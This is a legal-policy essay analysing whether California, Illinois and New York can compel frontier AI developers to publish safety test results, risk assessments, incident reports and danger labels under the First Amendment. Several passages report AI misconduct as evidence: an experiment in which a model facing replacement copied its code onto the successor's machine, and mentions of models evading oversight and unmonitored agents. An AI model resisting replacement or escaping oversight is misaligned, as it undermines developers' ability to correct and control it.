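The general summaries that developers posted under AB 2013, the training-data law, suggest that developers may be able to comply with a disclosure rule without telling people much. SB 53 is more specific about what developers must cover, but it also lets them summarize their assessments and choose their own tests.

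That freedom could limit the law's effect. A factory manager can compare the plant's carbon dioxide emissions with a competitor's in tons, but two developers may define and test for a dangerous capability differently. If emissions disclosure worked because companies could be compared with their competitors, a safety law would probably need some common measures to work in the same way. The state would have to choose them carefully, because the Ninth Circuit objected in *X Corp.* when California made companies describe their policies under headings the state had chosen. Requiring a score on a named test is less open to that objection than requiring a company's definition of hate speech.

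Catastrophes are probably too rare for any study to show directly that a disclosure law has prevented them. A state could more realistically measure whether developers test more models before release, use outside evaluators more often or fix problems that the tests reveal. It would then need expert evidence that those practices reduce the risk. Judge Srinivasan similarly wanted to assess the conflict-minerals rule by its effect on armed groups' income.

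The California legislature's finding that voluntary disclosure left gaps helps to justify a common requirement, but it does not show that any developer lied. If the state defended the rule as a way to prevent deception, it would need to show this by comparing developers' specific promises with what they did. For example, it could show that a company promised to test every new model and then released one untested. Illinois's audits should produce evidence of this kind from 2028.

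### Cost, redactions and thresholds

Under the First Amendment, the burden on speech matters most. Courts have objected to disclosures that crowd out a company's own message, such as a warning that fills a fifth of an advertisement or a notice in 13 languages. A report on a developer's website doesn't crowd out the developer's own message. The cost of compliance matters indirectly, because it can be so high that a company stops offering the product or talking about it.

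High costs can also defeat a law's purpose. In the conflict-minerals case, Randolph cited the SEC's own observation that the cost of compliance gave companies a reason to buy only from outside the region. An AI developer could avoid a costly transparency report by using a model only inside the company, where the public would learn less about it. SB 53 probably adds little to the costs of a developer that already publishes a framework and model cards, but Illinois's annual audits will add more. A legislature should ask for estimates of both costs.

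Redactions reduce the burden by letting developers protect trade secrets and security, and they make it harder to argue that a safety law takes a company's property. But they can remove the information that justifies the law. If a developer blacks out the test results and leaves only general assurances, a judge may reasonably ask what the public gains. SB 53 offers some protection against this by requiring companies to describe what they removed and why.

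Thresholds involve a similar trade-off. SB 53's revenue threshold makes the law less burdensome by exempting smaller companies from most of its duties. A challenger could answer that revenue measures a company's ability to pay rather than the danger of its models, and that the Supreme Court counted gaps in coverage against California's pregnancy-center law. The computing-power threshold is easier to defend because computing power has some connection with what a model can do. The revenue threshold is probably acceptable under intermediate scrutiny, since the Ninth Circuit let California enforce an emissions-reporting requirement that also has a revenue threshold. Under strict scrutiny, the state would need a better explanation of why a smaller company with an equally powerful model poses less of a problem.

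### What else could the state have done?

Judges regularly suggest voluntary disclosure as a milder alternative. The best evidence against it in the climate case was a 2011 study, cited by the Environmental Defense Fund, of electric utilities that had reported falling emissions to a voluntary federal registry. When the same companies had to report under standardized federal rules, 68 percent of them reported increases. According to the study, the companies had picked flattering figures for the voluntary registry. A state defending an AI law could look for similar selective reporting, such as developers publishing results for the tests their models passed and omitting the others.

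Government publication is a harder alternative for the state to rebut. Officials can test a released model themselves, but they cannot know what a developer found before release unless the developer tells them. The state would still have to compel a report, but it could publish the results in its own name. The emissions studies do not rule out this approach. In the program that Tomar studied, facilities reported to the EPA and the public gained access to the data later, so the study supports publication but does not show that companies have to do the publishing. It is better evidence against having officials collect the information and keep it secret.

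**Direct regulation** could mean requiring developers to run certain tests or to hold back a model that fails them. Under strict scrutiny, a judge may treat this as less restrictive of speech than a disclosure rule, as the Ninth Circuit did with emission limits. The state could reply that it does not yet know enough to set good standards and that disclosure is a way to learn. This is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure, but a company could answer that legislators and officials can learn from confidential reports. The failure of SB 1047, a stricter bill, would not help the state either, because political difficulty does not make an alternative legally unavailable.

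Business groups have also proposed relying on **fraud lawsuits**. SB 53 already forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the ban makes compulsory reports unnecessary. In the climate case, the Environmental Defense Fund answered this argument by pointing out that people often cannot tell that a company's claim is false until they have the facts a disclosure law would give them.

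Intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to rule out every alternative, but the SEC lost partly because it offered no evidence against those the manufacturers proposed.

### The record to compile before passing a law

Legislators should collect this evidence before they vote, since Randolph faulted Congress for not doing so with section 1502. SEC commissioner Troy Paredes had voted against the conflict-minerals rule for a similar reason, describing an "analytical gap" because the agency had not assessed whether the rule would help or make matters worse, as the D.C. Circuit noted. The Ninth Circuit's separate treatment of each kind of climate report means that a legislature needs evidence for each duty, including:

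- a stated purpose that the state is prepared to defend in every lawsuit about the law
- dated examples of the problem, such as missing test results or safety promises that a developer did not keep
- testimony from people who would use the information, such as insurers, investors, outside researchers and emergency planners, about what they would do differently
- studies of comparable disclosures, and a plan to measure whether developers change their practices
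- an account of what voluntary disclosure has failed to provide, what officials cannot discover for themselves, and why publication adds something to confidential reporting
- cost estimates, including for the smallest companies covered, and reasons for the thresholds
- examples of a completed report with realistic redactions, to show that the remaining text is still useful
- tests of how ordinary readers understand any wording that the law prescribes

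## Which facts about models and safety practice could developers be made to publish?

Requirements to disclose facts about a company's own past conduct are the easiest for a state to defend, but a court can still block them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that social media companies report their definitions of hate speech and their counts of flagged posts, removed posts and users' appeals. Judge Milan Smith (2024) treated the counts the same way as the definitions because the law made companies sort them under the same headings, such as "extremism or radicalization". A platform that counted a post under that heading would also reveal what it considered extreme.

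The table applies three questions from the climate-disclosure ruling to facts a state might require AI developers to disclose. Another useful question is who chose the disclosure's wording.

| Fact | The developer's own conduct? | A matter of record? | Relevant to a purchase or investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | Yes | Yes, though partly estimated | More to investors than to buyers |
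| Which safety tests the developer ran | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially to businesses that build on the model |
| Test results | Yes | Yes, if the setup is stated | Depends on the test |
| Outside evaluators and their access | Mostly | Yes | Indirectly, as a reason to trust the results |
| Security incidents and serious failures | Mostly | The event, but often not the cause | Yes |
| Text of the existing safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
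| Customers' misuse | No | Only in part | Weakly |
| Tests of models used only inside the company | Yes | Yes | To investors, if anyone |

### Release dates, intended uses and computing power

Serious objections to publishing a model's release date are hard to find, since the developer has usually announced it already. A company could argue that the rule therefore achieves nothing, but complying takes almost no effort, and a dated list of versions helps business customers work out which version an old test result describes.

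Intended uses are a slightly harder case. Smith listed several kinds of speech that the Ninth Circuit has treated as commercial even though they do more than propose a sale, including contract negotiations and warnings in shops. All of them communicated the terms of an actual or potential transaction. A developer's restrictions on use fit that description well, because customers have to accept them. The developer might object that a general-purpose model has no particular intended use, and that an injured person's lawyer will quote whatever the company writes. SB 53 eases this problem by letting the company choose its own words. But a state that made developers list the uses for which their models are unsafe would be asking them for a judgment.

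SB 53 uses computing power to determine which companies it covers but does not require them to publish the figure, as the bill before the House would. A state could defend this requirement by pointing out that the figure describes something the developer did and that outsiders need it to check who has to comply. Investors also have an interest in it because computing power is a major cost of making a frontier model.

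Buyers have less use for the number of operations used to train a model. A hospital, for example, wants to know how well the model works. The number also becomes a less reliable measure of danger over time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, predicts that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to make a model capable of catastrophic harm. Competitors could also use an exact figure to estimate a developer's costs. A range, or a statement of whether training exceeded 10^26 operations, would reveal less and still serve the state's purpose of showing who is covered. Since developers can estimate the total in more than one way, the rule should also require them to name their method.

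### Which tests a developer ran, and what it found

A list of completed safety tests closely resembles the line on a battery box stating whether the battery passed a fire test, because whether a developer ran a test is a matter of fact. The list also addresses a problem that legislators identified before they passed SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, model cards vary so much in detail that they can create a "false impression" that some models are inherently safer or better than others. A reader who sees one developer's two good scores may not realize that another developer ran twenty tests and published the bad results too.

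The state could require each developer to list the tests it ran, or it could name some tests and make every developer say whether it ran them. Naming the tests makes companies easier to compare, which seems to have mattered in the emissions studies. But a developer that skipped a named test would have to say so, even if it thought the test was badly designed. California's social media reports put platforms in a similar position.

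The social media law is only partly comparable, because whether a developer ran a biology test is not a political opinion. California's emissions law also makes companies use a measuring standard chosen by the state, and the Ninth Circuit still let the state require companies to report their own emissions. A short list of established tests therefore looks defensible, provided a developer can answer "not run", with or without an explanation.

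Test results raise a further difficulty because they can make the product look dangerous, as a high score on a test of weapons knowledge would. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be distinguishing, without saying so, between disclosures that explain how a product works and disclosures that make it look harmful or undercut the company's message, and that judges may be more cautious about the second kind.

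The developer could also argue, as the challengers who defeated the cancer warnings did, that a literally true statement can convey a disputed message. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to explore whether people without special training could get help making a pathogen. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A statement of that result would be true, but readers might easily take it to mean that the chatbots made an attack more likely. The result doesn't establish that, because knowing a pathogen's name is far from being able to produce it.

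This argument is weaker against a test score than against a cancer warning. California wrote the warning and put it on food, where shoppers had a few seconds to read it. A developer would write its own report and could explain beside the score that answering questions is not the same as building a weapon. The state should not undo this advantage by requiring a heading such as "Dangerous capabilities found".

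Results from tests of catastrophic risk can also help buyers, because many buyers are companies that build their own products on a frontier model. California's working group on frontier models thought that such companies could use transparency about risks and protections to adjust their own safety practices. For example, a company making a chemistry tutor needs to know how often the underlying model gives dangerous instructions, since it may have to add a filter. This gives the state a reason to require disclosure that is tied to a particular purchase, which is otherwise hard to find when a risk mostly threatens people other than the buyer.

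### One model with two scores

Readers may learn little from an accurate test score if they don't know the test conditions. For example, Model A might score 100 percent on a reasoning test when its developer uses a setup adapted for it, but only 70 percent with the test's standard setup, while a rival's Model B scores 80 percent with the standard setup.

Model B did better than Model A on the standard setup, but someone who saw only "100 percent" for Model A and "80 percent" for Model B would conclude that Model A had done much better on the same test. Publishing only Model A's lower score would also mislead, because readers wouldn't learn what the model can do with the right setup. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the company would probably prefer to publish the lower score, while the public would want to know what a determined user could achieve.

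A law could avoid both problems by requiring an entry for each setup that the developer tried:

| Model | Test | Setup | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Reasoning test | Adapted for Model A | 100 percent | March |
| Model A | Reasoning test | Standard | 70 percent | March |

Neither entry requires the developer to call the model intelligent, safe or dangerous, or to say which score is the "real" one. The developer could argue for the higher score in the next paragraph. An actual entry would need the exact model version, the test date, and any tools or extra software the model could use. It should also give the number of attempts, since the best result from ten runs isn't comparable to the result of a single run.

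Engineers could still disagree about whether a small change to the instructions makes a setup "adapted". The law can mostly avoid that dispute by requiring developers to state what they changed rather than choose a label. It could let the test's publisher define the standard setup, as long as the entry includes the test's version.

The Ninth Circuit accepted emissions totals as factual even though they depend on choices of method. A test score likewise depends on someone's choice of which puzzles measure reasoning, so that choice alone shouldn't keep the score from counting as purely factual. "The model scored 70 percent on this test under these conditions" is a fact even if the test is a poor measure of reasoning, but "The model reasons at 70 percent of human level" is not. The word "passed" is less clear-cut. It is safe if the test's publisher set a passing score in advance, but if the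 state set one because it considers lower-scoring models unacceptable, the word starts to look like the state's own verdict.

### Who checked the model, and how much could they see?

SB 53 requires large developers to summarize the "extent" to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A company might try to satisfy this by saying that it consulted leading experts. A more useful rule would require developers to publish the evaluators' names and the dates of their work. Developers would also have to disclose whether the evaluators could test the model without its usual safeguards, whether they saw internal documents, and whether the developer could edit or block their report.

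The developer decided what access to give and presumably kept a copy of the contract, so it can disclose this information without estimating anything, even if it objects that the information concerns someone else's conduct. Evaluators may want to stay anonymous, particularly if they handle information about weapons. The law could allow that and still require the developer to describe their access and any financial ties. Buyers might not care about the evaluator itself, but they need to know how much it saw to judge how much its approval is worth.

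Akerman treats auditors' findings under the Illinois law as factual information, alongside a developer's protocols and incidents. It is a fact that an auditor reached a conclusion, but the acrylamide decision shows that a state cannot make a disputed conclusion uncontroversial just by attributing it to somebody. A state could more easily defend requiring publication of an auditor's finding that a developer skipped a test required by its own framework than a finding that the framework is too weak.

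### Thefts, failures and deceptive models

A public incident report could state that someone copied a model's weights on a certain date, or that a model deleted a customer's files. Every US state already makes companies tell people about some thefts of their personal data, so officials have long experience with this kind of disclosure. Customers who depend on a model would want to know if it had failed badly, and investors would want to know if someone had stolen the company's most valuable asset. It matters little that an outsider committed the theft, since a company can report a fire in its own factory even if an arsonist started it.

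Developers have stronger objections to the timing and detail of such reports. Early accounts of a break-in are often wrong, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed would help the next attacker. A law could let developers delay a report until they have fixed the weakness, and let them correct the report later. It could also limit the public report to the date, the system affected, what happened, and whether the problem continues.

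A disclosure rule needs more careful wording when it covers incidents in which a model seems to deceive its developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an experiment in which a model due to be replaced inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. Staff wrote that this suggested "a goal of self-preservation". The copying would appear in computer logs, but the goal is an interpretation. Developers should therefore have to report publicly what the model did, what instructions it had received and which controls it got around. A developer that thinks the model was following its instructions too literally should not have to describe it as scheming.

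### Publishing a policy, and being told to write one

A law requiring a developer to publish its existing safety framework would not dictate the topics or wording, and the text would help readers see how the company decides whether to release a model. In *X Corp.*, Smith wrote that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies "may be commercial speech", unlike its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them.

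That sentence gives states less protection than they might hope. The court used the word "may" and expressly declined to decide whether California could require companies to disclose the text of their terms and describe in general how they enforced them. X had not appealed the trial judge's refusal to block a separate duty to post terms publicly. The case then settled. According to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*, companies still have to publish their terms and tell state officials about changes twice a year, and California agreed to pay X $350,000 in legal fees. Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out* reports that a federal court entered final judgment on 4 March 2025. The appeals court never ruled on the surviving duties.

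Other courts have upheld requirements for factual, uncontroversial disclosures of terms of service under a less demanding test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*. But law professor Eric Goldman, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, thinks individual companies still have strong arguments against California's remaining disclosure duties. He also doubts that anyone will benefit once compliance teams have watered down what they publish.

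SB 53 requires a large developer to write, post and follow a framework that covers the state's ten topics. The law challenged in *X Corp.* required companies to report a policy on hate speech only if they already had one. California cited that limit to defend its chosen topics, but Smith called it "immaterial or at least non-dispositive" because the speech was noncommercial either way. One of the provisions that the court blocked covered only "existing policies" on the listed kinds of content. So adding "if any" to a list of politically contentious topics does not protect the list.

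It therefore matters whether catastrophic risk is contentious in that sense. Akerman contrasts hate speech with the subjects in the Illinois law and observes that nobody appears to dispute the importance of a policy on catastrophic risks. That seems right for stolen model weights and biological weapons, but less clearly so for models that evade human control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges "considerable disagreement among experts" about how much risk rogue or deceptive AI poses. A developer that regards the idea as science fiction would still have to describe its approach to models getting around oversight. It could compare this requirement with California's climate-risk reports. Morrison Foerster explains that the Ninth Circuit objected to value judgments in those reports on a contested subject, within a format chosen by the state.

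The state could argue that SB 53 regulates conduct and that the writing it requires is incidental. A city can require a theater to prepare a fire plan, and the plan does not become political speech because the owner doubts the risk of fire. This argument is strong for duties such as protecting model weights. But a fire code usually specifies exits and extinguishers, whereas SB 53 lets the developer decide almost everything about its framework. The less a law requires a company to do beyond publishing, the more publication looks like the law's purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety", which does not help the state's argument.

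New York courts have been more receptive to required policies, even about hate speech. In June 2026, the state's highest court concluded that a law on how social media companies deal with "hateful conduct" does not require them to adopt the state's definition of the term. For that reason, the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). The Second Circuit will consider the ruling in a federal lawsuit over the same law.

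Two months later, federal judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which covers much the same subjects as the California reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Cronan wrote that the law requires companies only "to speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but this one suggests that New York's framework requirement might survive even if a court in California blocked the very similar one in SB 53.

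A cautious legislature could put the two duties in separate sections. The first would make developers post any written policy on safety testing, release decisions and security, with the date and all earlier versions. The second would list the topics that a framework must cover. If a court blocked the list, the public would still see the existing policies. The first section would somewhat resemble the Texas and Florida social media laws, which required general information about moderation without naming controversial topics. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits applied *Zauderer* to those laws, and Smith accepted that they were different from California's. But if only the first section survived, a company could avoid disclosure by leaving its policies vague or unwritten, which is presumably why California did not stop at existing documents.

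SB 53 also requires developers to give reasons for material changes to their frameworks. *X Corp.* makes that requirement legally risky, although Sokhansanj and Arnold note that *Zauderer*'s lenient test has also been applied to an SEC requirement that companies give their reasons for buying back shares. "We replaced this test because newer models all get full marks" is mostly a factual reason, while "we now consider the danger small" is an opinion about risk. Publishing the old and new texts side by side would show what changed without requiring a reason.

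### What customers do with a model

A state might also want developers to publish how often people use a model to plan crimes or attack computers. This requirement would be similar to the reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions, which the Ninth Circuit found "insufficiently tethered" to a company's own operations.

An AI developer can learn about misuse more easily than a company that has to ask a supplier for its records, because much of the misuse passes through the developer's own servers. But the developer usually sees only part of what happens. It may see a request for computer code without knowing whether the customer used the code to test a network or to break into one. If another company has built an app on the model, that company, rather than the developer, may know who the users are. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, it may not see how the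 model is used at all.

It would be safer to ask how the developer responded, including how many accounts it closed under its own rule against cyberattacks, how many cases it referred to the police, and how long it took to act. Those are facts about its own past decisions, and it has the records.

Requiring even these numbers carries some legal risk. The social media counts blocked in *X Corp.* included posts the platforms had acted on. Asking AI developers about weapons and hacking instead of misinformation may not remove the risk. One of California's six categories, the distribution of controlled substances, was also mainly about crime, and the court blocked it with the others without discussing it separately. A state should therefore keep counts of criminal misuse separate from any count that involves political speech, and let developers use the categories in their own rules.

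The numbers would also be easy to misread, because a developer that monitors its service carefully will find more misuse than one that hardly looks. The more responsible company may therefore appear to have the more dangerous model. If the state wants the figures to help people choose a model, it should also ask what share of the service each developer monitors and how. For downloadable models, the only accurate answer may be that the developer does not monitor use.

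### Models that nobody can buy

Some frontier models never go on sale. A company may instead use one internally to write its software or help develop the next model. The developer can then argue that facts about the model are not commercial speech because there is no transaction for them to describe. If a court agrees, the state has to satisfy strict scrutiny, even if it requires only a date and a test score.

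The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, which gives a state a good safety reason to ask for disclosures that early. But this reason does not create a commercial transaction, so the state would have to find one elsewhere.

Disclosures about an unreleased model might count as commercial speech because they relate to the sale of the company's own shares. The Ninth Circuit accepted emissions reports as commercial speech because they "bear on capital transactions", although companies don't sell their emissions. A developer that raises money partly because it has a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position, even if the public cannot buy its shares. The theft of that model, or a costly failure it caused, could affect what the company is worth.

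As with emissions, the argument from investors' interests needs a limit. Smith rejected a similar argument about users, using the example of a law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some people would choose a platform on that basis, but the disclosure would still not be commercial speech. A theft of weights has a clear financial effect, while a middling score on a safety test of a small experimental model probably has none.

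The state could also treat the internal model as part of how the company makes a product it does sell. If an unreleased model writes much of the code for a commercial one, a buyer may have reason to ask how the company checked that code, just as a meat label can tell shoppers where the animal was slaughtered. The state could require the developer to say whether it used an unreleased model in this way and which checks it made, without demanding a full report on the unreleased model.

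A third option is for the state to wait until a developer releases a model, then require the company to publish the model's earlier history, including tests and serious incidents from the months when only employees could use it. By then, the facts would describe a product. But the public would learn about those months late, and would learn nothing about models the company never releases.

A public reporting duty would probably fail if it covered a model with no connection to a sale or an investment. The state's interest in preventing a catastrophe is compelling, but the developer could easily point to a less restrictive alternative, such as confidential reporting. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but before passing the bill, legislators instead required confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

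## Can developers be made to judge or label the danger of their own models?

Most readers can't tell from a test score how dangerous a model is, so legislators may want the developer, which knows the model best, to publish its own conclusion. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large frontier developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A legislature could also ask developers about a model's political values, or write a danger label and make them display it. These duties are all harder to defend than a duty to publish facts, and the label is the hardest.

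### Published assessments of catastrophic risk

A developer challenging the summaries that SB 53 requires would probably start with SB 261, California's climate-risk law. Stempel reports that all three Ninth Circuit judges thought SB 261 made companies share "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject. A catastrophic-risk assessment has much in common with the climate reports that SB 261 requires.

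A climate-risk report under SB 261 and a catastrophic-risk assessment under SB 53 both involve prediction. The report had to cover future laws and lawsuits, and the assessment covers whether a model will contribute to a future disaster. The state also chose the framing of both. SB 261 used an international task force's headings, and SB 53 defines which catastrophes count. A developer that worries more about mass unemployment, or thinks excessive caution is the greater danger, still has to write about weapons and models that escape control. Experts disagree about how likely those events are.

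Gibson Dunn (2025), the business groups' law firm, called the SB 261 reports "narrative statements, speculative risk analyses, and policy views on climate change". A developer's lawyers could describe a catastrophic-risk summary in almost the same words. According to JD Supra, one judge at the climate hearing asked how a company could discuss its strategy's resilience or its oversight of risk without making evaluative judgments. A developer would probably also have to make evaluative judgments to explain whether its safeguards are good enough.

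California could reply that the developer is assessing its own product. SB 261 required companies to report how a changing climate, and other people's reactions to it, might affect their business, which a company can't test by experiment. A developer can ask its model a set of questions about pathogens, try to get around the safeguards and record what happens. Makers of drugs and medical devices do comparable analyses, and drug makers list the dangers they find on the label for doctors. The majority in the climate case compared emissions figures to product warnings, and a report on a model's dangers is much closer to a product warning than those figures are.

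The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) also helps the state. Oregon makes drug companies report large price increases and the factors that contributed to them. Explaining a price takes some judgment, yet the court accepted the reports as commercial speech.

Each side is right about part of the assessment. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, a developer can test whether its model gives useful instructions and whether its safeguards block them. But it has to guess whether someone with the motive, money and equipment will try, and how many people would die despite the efforts of doctors and police. Those answers depend on strangers, much as companies had to guess at their suppliers' emissions. A law that requires developers to assess only the model and its safeguards is therefore much safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that requires them to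 estimate the probability of an attack.

The state can also argue that only part of the Ninth Circuit's objection to SB 261 applies to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster, the court objected both to SB 261's predictions and to its "normative assessments" of how climate change should influence a company's plans. An SB 53 transparency report must give the results of a risk assessment, but the developer doesn't have to say whether the remaining risk is worth taking. However, a developer that releases a model has implicitly decided that the risk is acceptable.

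The state would have to show that the required opinion is technical. An engineer's view that a bridge can carry a certain load is technical, but the view that the bridge is safe enough to open also depends on how much risk the public should bear. Letting developers reach any conclusion they like would not be enough. Platforms could also give any opinion they liked in the reports blocked in *X Corp.*, and the court still objected that California forced them to reveal a "policy opinion about contentious issues", as AEI quotes it.

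### When an outside reviewer doubts the grounds for a rating

Anthropic's risk reports, which it began publishing before SB 53 took effect, show how much judgment such an assessment can contain. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", a considered opinion that no test produces directly.

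In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Outside experts may not accept the grounds for such a rating. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. A reader could agree with that conclusion and still believe that the risk is very low. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

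The reason for a low rating affects what to expect from the next model. Safeguards that keep the risk low might also work on a more capable model, but if the risk is low only because the model can't do much harm, it could rise as soon as a more capable one arrives. If a law made a developer publish only the word "low", readers would not learn which reason applied or how good the evidence for it was.

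Both sides in a lawsuit could use METR's review of the February report. A developer could argue that a rating is an opinion if experts who have studied the evidence disagree about whether it supports the rating. The state could answer that the experts disagreed about evidence, as engineers often do, and that neither position was ideological. The state's answer seems good enough to support treating the summaries as commercial speech. It probably doesn't bring them under *Zauderer*, because a conclusion is hardly "uncontroversial" when an independent evaluator finds the grounds for it inadequate.

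Ratings can also change within months, as Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk did. In the conflict-minerals ruling, Judge Randolph asked whether a court should judge a required statement by what people knew when the legislature passed the law, when an agency wrote the rule, or later, but he did not answer. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of an egg producers' group that regulators had barred from advertising that eggs don't raise cholesterol. In 2015 a government advisory committee found "no appreciable relationship" between cholesterol in food and in the blood. A dated test result mostly avoids this problem, because later research may change what the score means but not the score itself.

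Parts of Anthropic's August report are closer to a record of events. The blogger thezvi discusses two such sections in *Anthropic Risk Report*, one about training on misaligned behavior during a production run and the other about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A state could require developers to describe such lapses publicly without making them rate the overall risk.

In the Ninth Circuit, a duty to summarize how a model and its safeguards performed in tests would probably count as commercial speech and have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. A duty to forecast catastrophes would probably face strict scrutiny and fail. SB 53 requires "summaries" of assessments and their results, which could be read as imposing either duty. California could improve its position by announcing, before anyone sues, that it reads the word to require only summaries of test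 performance.

### A model's values, bias and politics

None of the three state frontier laws makes developers describe a model's political values. Legislators may be tempted to require this, because people who ask a chatbot about immigration or abortion may want to know whether its developer trained it to favor one side.

A law requiring developers to report how their models define and handle hate speech, misinformation and extremism would closely resemble the law in *X Corp.*, except that it would cover a model's answers instead of users' posts. The developer would have to use the state's categories, and its report would imply a view on how a model should treat each one.

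The state could point out that some developers already have written guidelines for their models' behavior. But the Ninth Circuit held that beliefs do not become commercial speech merely because a company has "memorialized" them in a policy (quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). Goldman also mentions *Volokh v. James*, in which a federal trial judge in New York applied strict scrutiny to another social media transparency law. New York courts have since been more receptive to such laws, so a developer would probably prefer to sue in California.

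The state may have a stronger case with AI models than with social media platforms, because a platform's policy governs what other people may say, while a developer's guidelines govern how its own product behaves. A school choosing an AI tutor, for example, has a practical reason to ask whether it will answer questions about evolution. However, the developer could argue that the model's answers are the company's own speech, like articles in a newspaper, and courts have not settled whether they are. If a court agreed, a law requiring the developer to explain the model's politics would look like a law requiring a newspaper to explain its editorial line.

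It is particularly difficult to make a company report "bias", because bias depends on a view of what a fair answer would be. One legislator may call a model's answer about climate change accurate while another calls it biased. Sokhansanj and Arnold consider a requirement to assess possible bias harder to defend than a requirement to disclose facts such as the sources of training data. They advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. Avoiding such requirements protects developers from both political parties, since a court that let one state demand reports on "hateful" answers would find it hard to stop another from demanding reports on "woke" ones.

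A state could ask about a model's behavior instead. For example, a developer might report that its model refused 4 of 100 requests for an essay supporting a policy and 31 of 100 requests for an essay opposing it. Those numbers are facts, but if the state chooses which policies to test, it is deciding which questions have two respectable sides, and that raises the objection from *X Corp.* again. It would be safer to ask developers which topics they have instructed a model to avoid, though even that list could reveal a political opinion.

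A requirement to disclose differences in accuracy is easier to defend. If a medical model misses 5 percent of skin cancers in patients with light skin and 15 percent in patients with dark skin, a hospital needs both figures. The law can require them without making the developer call its model discriminatory.

Safety researchers also use "values" in a less political sense, to mean the goals a model would pursue if nobody were watching. A law could require developers to say whether their models share human values in this sense, but nobody has a reliable way to check the answer. Even Anthropic's long August report was consistent with two different ratings of the risk from misaligned models, so readers would learn little from a one-line answer. A developer can more easily state which tests for deception it ran and what the model did in them.

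### "Not found to be catastrophe-safe"

A legislature that distrusts developers' assessments might dictate the conclusion they must publish. Suppose a statute defines a model as "catastrophe-safe" if an independent evaluator has found that it scores below set limits on four tests, covering biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The statute requires the developer to describe any other model on its website as "not found to be catastrophe-safe".

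This invented label is very close to the 2015 phrase, "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Both are negative, depend on a statutory definition, and apply to a company that doesn't know the answer. The AI label is less accusing in one respect, because it concerns what the company's own product might do rather than the company's share of the blame for a war. But most readers would probably take it to mean that the model might cause a catastrophe and the developer had released it anyway, rather than that tests were missing.

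That reading combines a disputed prediction with a moral accusation. The majority in the climate case let California require companies to report their own emissions partly because no company had to "assign moral significance" to them, a phrase WilmerHale quotes from the opinion. A court could easily decide that the AI label does require a company to make that kind of moral judgment.

The label might not help buyers either. If the limits are strict, every frontier model could fail, and a hospital comparing two models would see the same label on both. The state would then have trouble showing that the label does any good.

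The label would fail in the D.C. Circuit even if the statute defined its terms. On this point, Randolph cited a 2006 decision about video games. Illinois had ordered shops to put a sticker with the number 18 on "sexually explicit" games, and had defined that term in the statute. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reasoned that this was only the state's definition and that a game's maker might have a different one. A developer could likewise believe that its monitoring makes a model safe, even if the statute's four tests do not cover monitoring.

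The SEC had relied on *Meese v. Keene* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let the government classify certain Canadian films as "political propaganda" under a statutory definition. Randolph replied that nobody in that case had to use those words. The required label only identified the films' source, and the man who sued was free to remove it before showing them. This distinction suggests that a state could instead publish its own list of models that it has not found to be catastrophe-safe.

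Judge Srinivasan, who dissented in 2015, might not accept the AI label either, because he thought some phrases remain opinions however a statute defines them. "Catastrophe-safe" seems to be one such phrase, since people usually call something safe when they consider its risks acceptable. "DRC conflict free" at least looked like a technical term, so a reader might look it up. A state could choose an equally technical name for its AI label, but then fewer people would understand it.

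A disclaimer such as "California law requires this statement" would show readers who chose the words but not that the developer disagrees with them, and some readers might trust the label more because a government wrote it. California's glyphosate warning attributed its claim to an international agency and still failed in court.

A developer's freedom to add its own comments helps the government's case more, at least on a website. Srinivasan cited *Milavetz* (2010), in which the Supreme Court counted a speaker's ability to add information in favor of lenient review. But a developer has much less room to comment on a chatbot's opening screen, where most users would see the label and few would open a longer explanation.

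The conflict-minerals rule already allowed a definition, a disclaimer and further comment, and the court struck the phrase down anyway. A court elsewhere could prefer Srinivasan's reasoning, but a legislature would take a large risk by relying on it.

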